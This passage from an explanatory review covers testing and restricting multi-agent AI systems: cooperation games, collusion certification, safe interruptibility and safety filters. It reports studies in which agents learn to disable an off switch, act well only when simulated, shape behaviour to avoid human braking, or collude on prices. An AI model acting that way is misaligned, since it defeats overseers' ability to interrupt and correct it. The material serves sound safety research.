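In those markets, an outsider imposed the penalties, but a group can also punish its own members. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven agents and a shared fund. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each agent then received an equal share of 1.6 times the total contributions. The group therefore earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each agent earned the most by contributing nothing.

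Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups with separate funds. Members of one group could reward or punish each other. Each punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

| Model | Rounds spent in the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 |
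| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Each agent would have earned 52 if everyone had contributed everything and nobody had punished anyone, or 40 if nobody had contributed anything. The o3-mini agents contributed more than half their tokens but still earned less than 40, presumably because they spent so much punishing each other. The Llama agents cooperated best and used almost no punishment.

Penalties can't discipline agents that are free to leave, and the o1-mini agents mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative, but all the models they tested are now old.

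### Identity, logs and market rules

Some researchers would build restrictions into the markets where agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. They define its permeability as how much events inside and outside it affect each other. For example, if agents traded credits that nobody could exchange for money, a crash inside would do less damage outside.

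They want the guardrails in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often can't supervise them in real time. A fully sealed sandbox would be safest, but they acknowledge it would have little value.

A related paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* by Tomašev and others, proposes giving each agent a permanent, unforgeable identity and keeping an unalterable record of what agents do. It also proposes using smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met.

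These tools would fill gaps in the restrictions described so far. An agent that could register under a new name after every warning would never pay a fine, so the ladder of penalties needs permanent identities. A shared record could show that two agents had together revealed Dana's pay. A smart contract could hold a buyer's money until the seller delivered, so neither would have to trust the other.

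Each tool also has limits. An identity shows which account acted, but the account's owner may have changed its model or prompt, or may control several accounts. A smart contract can check that a payment arrived, but not that two firms set their prices independently. Agents may also avoid the rules by trading elsewhere, which is another form of leakage.

A public record could even make collusion easier. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, sellers kept prices high when each could see what the other had charged, and a public record would give every seller that information. Showing the record only to a regulator, or publishing it after a delay, would be safer, but outsiders would be less able to check the regulator's work.

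*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes certification instead. Before an agent could make market decisions, it would have to pass secret, regularly changing tests of whether it prices competitively against a variety of other agents. The certificate would cover one model with one prompt, and any later change would void it.

Critics could object that human managers may lawfully follow a rival's prices, so certification would hold machines to a stricter standard. The paper argues that this is legal for people only because they find such coordination hard to sustain, which may not be true of AI agents. It proposes treating reasoning agents as likely to collude until tests show otherwise. That presumption seems too broad given the paper's results, since GPT-5.4 priced competitively after a one-sentence instruction. But the results also support testing each model, because the same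 instruction made the small DeepSeek sellers charge more.

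## Test the restriction, including while agents learn

An agent that behaves well with the partners in one test may do badly with others, especially if they have adapted to its restriction. A tester can find out by keeping the restricted agent the same and changing everyone else:

1. Test it with ordinary partners, such as typical drivers or the firms already in the market.
2. Test it with unfamiliar partners, such as newcomers that follow different conventions.
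3. Train partners to do as well as they can against this particular restriction.
4. Let groups of agents change their behaviour together, including groups that contain the restricted agent.
5. Lift the restriction and repeat all the tests.

The last step is easy to skip, but the other results can be misleading without it. The table gives the firms' total output in the quantity game with four versions of firm 2, when firm 1 may make at most 27 units.

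| Firm 2 | Total with the cap | Total without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making 36 out of habit | 63 | 72 |
| Always makes 54 | 81 | 81 |
| Makes its best response | 67.5 | 72 |
| Colludes with firm 1 to maximize joint profit | 54 | 54 |

When firm 2 always makes 54, firm 1 makes 27 with or without the cap, because that is its best response. A tester who skipped the last step might wrongly blame the cap for the high total. The cap doesn't affect collusion either, since the firms earn the most together by making 54 in total.

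If the restriction can change during learning, as when a program chooses among contracts, the tester has to try every version the program might choose.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, had pairs of four-legged robots race to each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers measured each robot's exploitability, which is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than it would with perfect play. In a symmetric game, perfect play wins as often as it loses, so exploitability is that opponent's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games.

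Nobody can test against every opponent, so Wu and colleagues used the strongest from a pool of robots trained by nine methods. That opponent scored 0.11 against robots that had trained with a safety filter in place, and 0.54 to 0.75 against the rest. These scores are probably too low, because the opponents weren't trained to beat a particular robot.

Testing one opponent at a time also misses gains that a group could make by acting together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) defines coalition exploitability as the largest average gain per member that any group could get by changing its actions together. When firm 1 makes 27 units under the cap and firm 2 makes its best response of 40.5, neither firm can gain alone. If firm 2 cut its output to 27, their joint profit would rise by about 182, or an average of 91 each. Firm 2 would lose from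 this change unless firm 1 paid it, and the measure assumes that members can make such payments.

Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, so a tester can't usually check them all. Small groups whose members affect the same agents are a sensible place to start.

### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it | Likely problem if it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of runs that break the guarantee | A false assumption about the other agents, or a mistake in the model |
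| Leakage | The others' offsetting change, divided by the restricted agent's change | The restriction covers too few agents |
| Cost to the restricted agent | Its payoff without the restriction, minus its payoff with it | The restriction is too tight, or the wrong agent bears it |
| Cost to third parties | The same calculation for people with no move in the game | The designer's objective left them out |
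| Interventions | Share of steps on which the supervisor changes an action | The agent relies on the supervisor to stay safe |
| Deadlocks | Share of runs in which agents stay safe but stop making progress | The permitted sets are safe only because agents wait |

No single measure is enough to test a restriction. In Wu and colleagues' trials against a human attacker, one defending robot avoided safety violations for ten rounds by walking passively across the field, but it never held the human off for a full round.

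The tester should also measure violations separately from whatever triggers the supervisor. The fines for language-model firms relied on some of the same signs as the collusion score, so firms could improve their score without lowering prices.

### Matched runs

The fairest way to test a restriction is to start two runs from identical conditions, one with the restriction and one without. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) did this with a safety filter for robots whose controllers turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In one set of 500 pairs, the filter made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe. The share of safe runs rose from 40.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of 23.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 19.0 to 27.2).

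Unmatched runs would have shown only the net improvement, not the seven new failures, which a designer most needs to study. But the filter could look ahead with an exact simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have.

A tester can't return human drivers to the same starting conditions, so the nearest substitute is to switch the restriction on and off at random, with each period long enough for people to notice and adapt.

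### How many trials are enough

If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

| Failure rate *p* | 1/*p* trials | Chance that none of them fails | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |

If the restriction fails at a rate of *p* per trial, a tester who runs 1/*p* trials has more than one chance in three of seeing no failures. About 3/*p* trials without a failure are enough to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, because at rate *p* the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials is (1 − *p*)^(3/*p*), roughly e⁻³, or 5 percent. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/*p* trials in total for the same confidence.

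Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their figure of 30 billion miles for self-driving cars on 1/*p*. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatality.

By the same arithmetic, the passive robot's ten safe rounds rule out only violation rates above about 26 percent. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which is good evidence of a rate below 1 in 600 over the whole set of tests. But the tests covered six set-ups with 300 episodes each, so the limit for any single set-up is 1 in 100, and two of the set-ups had only one robot. The episodes in each set-up also came from only three training runs, and a fourth might have produced a worse robot.

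Testers can get results sooner by counting near misses, such as the times a safety driver takes over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can keep this number low by testing on easy roads, and that near misses may not predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases. Testing against opponents trained to cause failures also saves time, but it can't show how often failures happen in everyday use, because ordinary partners may rarely do what those opponents do.

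### When a simulator stops being accurate

Simulators make billions of trials practical, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that a simulator that is accurate for one driving program may not be accurate for the next. In their example, a simulator has predicted one program's accident rate to within one in a billion. A new program then confuses other drivers and causes a crash with probability one in 100 million. If the simulator doesn't model this confusion, its estimate will omit a risk ten times larger than its supposed margin of error.

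This can happen even when the new program behaves normally. The designer of the crossing limited the first vehicle to going 6 percent of the time. A simulator in which the second vehicle still went one time in six would have predicted only a sixth of the crashes that occurred after the second driver noticed the limit and adjusted.

Whenever the restriction changes, the tester has to recheck the simulator against new observations of how other agents respond. Developers may also tune a car to pass a fixed list of driving scenarios without making it safer in other situations.

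### Failures of agents and failures of cooperation

When a test goes badly, the designer needs to know whether an agent failed its owner or the agents failed to work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these two failures in games where each person delegates to one agent.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. The autobahn is the best response whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4.

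| Measure | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its owner's | A car takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the beachfront |
| Individual capability | An agent's result with its best and worst possible responses | A car miscalculates which road is better |
| Collective alignment | The agents' preferences with one another's | Each car wants the autobahn to itself |
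| Collective capability | The agents' total payoff with the worst equilibrium and the best joint action | The cars can't arrange to take turns |

Each measure has a maximum of 1. For individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues put the two sets of preferences on a common scale, measure the distance between them, and subtract half that distance from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.

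If each car could have the autobahn to itself, both would get 6. The average falls from 6 to 4 because their preferences conflict, and from 4 to 3 because they fail to coordinate. If the passengers want the same things as their cars, making the cars more obedient would not help. Banning one car from the autobahn would raise the average from 3 to 4, although the banned car would get 2 instead of 3.

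Even perfect control of each agent can lead to bad outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some two-player games with a single equilibrium, perfectly aligned, capable agents lose almost everything their owners could have gained. In their experiments on small random games, the owners' average payoff rose with each of the four measures.

Tests should include the agents both alone and together, because a tester who sees only one setting can't tell how well they would do in the other. Even with both, capability is harder to estimate than alignment, because the tester has to compare what the agents achieved with alternatives they may never have tried.

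### Learning from other agents' interruptions

Agents also learn from a supervisor's interventions. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn to drive quickly, with a small penalty for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because this keeps Adam from braking. Later, when Adam needs to slow down for snow, he is afraid to brake because Bob's car is too close.

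Adam's car still obeys him, and Bob has never interrupted his own car. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong doesn't cover this case well. Under that definition, a single agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning what would be best without them. With several agents, what is best for one depends on what the others do.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn. It has two conditions:

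- The agents keep trying every action in every situation, even as the probability that they obey an interruption approaches 1.
- Given the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action, what an agent learns from a step doesn't depend on how likely interruptions are.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *s*, *a*, *θ*) = P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *s*, *a*).

*Q* stands for the agents' estimates of the reward each action will bring, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and *θ* is the probability of obeying an interruption.

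Whether agents meet this condition depends on what they observe. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. Agent B normally picks each number half the time, but an operator now forces it to play 1 on 80 percent of steps, so it plays 0 on only 10 percent.

An independent learner sees only its own actions. If agent A learns this way, its estimate for playing 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because the estimate depends on how often the operator steps in. A joint-action learner sees every agent's action and keeps a separate estimate for each joint action. Its estimates are 1 for (0, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), however often the operator steps in.

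El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if, given the situation, the joint action and the current estimates, neither the update nor the recorded experience depends on the probability of interruption. Q-learning, a common method, is neutral, but the standard version of Sarsa, another method, is not, because it learns from the agent's next action, which an operator may have forced.

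Independent learners can fail even with a neutral rule, but they satisfy the definition if they discard every step on which any agent was interrupted. In the matching game, B again plays 0 half the time on the remaining steps, and A's estimate returns to 0.5. To do this, every agent must receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted. Adam's car would have to signal Bob's each time Adam braked, and a rival company's cars might not send that signal.

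Discarding steps can also bias what the agents learn. For example, if an operator marked every step that ended in a ditch as interrupted, the agents would learn that ditches were unreachable. The proof avoids this by assuming that interruptions don't depend on a step's outcome.

Exploring enough can take a long time. In one schedule that works, each of *m* agents explores with a probability of 1 divided by the *m*th root of the number of visits to a situation. After 10,000 visits, this probability is 1 percent with two agents but still 10 percent with four. The definition also allows interruptions to influence which of several equilibria the agents reach.

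### Learners that avoid the supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares how learning algorithms adapt when a supervisor changes an agent's actions. Some algorithms learn as if the agent's chosen actions always took effect, so the agent has no incentive to get around the supervisor. Others take the changes into account, and the agent may learn to avoid interventions that reduce its reward.

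Ignoring the changes isn't always safer. In one simulated world, agents could disable their own off switch, and in another they could drink whisky that made their later movements erratic. The algorithms that left the switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

In a third environment, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it do the real task, whose reward had a flaw the agent could exploit. One algorithm learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. A tester should therefore make tests hard for the agent to distinguish from real use.

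### Removing the filter after training

Some designers want to use a filter only during training, because running it later is slow or requires communication between robots. Gadipudi and colleagues trained three simulated robots by a standard method, with a filter that prevented collisions. Once the researchers removed the filter after training, the robots collided in 98.3 percent of episodes.

The filter had hidden the danger in two ways. It replaced many unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so the robots learned to overvalue those proposals. It also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of getting out of one.

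Gadipudi and colleagues made the robots learn only from actions they had actually carried out, which reduced collisions to 8.0 percent of episodes. When they also created artificial near-collisions and trained the robots to copy the filter's outputs, there were no collisions in this test. When they ran the same controller on 16 robots without retraining, collisions occurred in 7.0 percent of episodes, so testers should try groups larger than those used in training.

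A designer can instead keep the filter during both training and operation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a single agent can eventually reach the best safe performance this way if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent as little as possible. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to two competing agents, provided that both take only safe actions.

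Adding a filter only after training works less well than training with it. In the symmetric robot game, adding it afterward raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, one method's win rate fell from 68 to 46 percent, while its share of safe games stayed at about 70 percent. Robots trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so it had to intervene often.

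### Handing back control

A supervisor can prevent one accident but leave the agent more likely to have another. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran matched flights, with and without a temporary override, of a simulated drone that relied on memory to avoid other aircraft. In 15 percent of pairs, the drone collided after getting control back but did not collide in the uninterrupted flight. The researchers excluded pairs with a collision during the override or just after it, to avoid attributing the supervisor's mistakes to the drone.

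Long overrides did the most harm. In 48 percent of mission pairs, the drone completed the uninterrupted mission but failed the one interrupted by a single 20-step override. With four overrides of five steps each, this happened in about 30 percent of pairs. Clearing the drone's memory when it regained control made collisions more likely, because this also erased useful information.

When a supervisor replaced the drone's action during training, Conrad and colleagues didn't use that step to judge the drone's own choices, much as independent learners discard interrupted steps. They still used it to train the drone's memory. Telling the drone when its action had been replaced, and redesigning its memory to use that information, reduced the collision rate after the drone regained control from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. The other aircraft did not react to the drone, so the tests don't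 show how an override affects what other agents do.

Language-model agents also have trouble after interruptions. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was carrying it out on a website. Agents based on six strong models often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

An agent also has to decide which of its partners' suggestions to follow. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, use a puzzle with four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The agent must test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. It should turn over U and 9, but a partner suggests 8, which can't disprove the rule. Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard training doesn't teach a model to tell helpful suggestions from misleading ones. To discourage the model from agreeing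 just because a partner proposed something, their method penalizes it for answering differently than it would if told that the suggestion was no help.

That kind of judgement is appropriate for a partner's suggestion but not for an operator's order to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for stop and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. It also recommends that whoever controls the environment reverse the agent's effects when necessary, since an agent that has stopped may already have placed orders that other agents are acting on.
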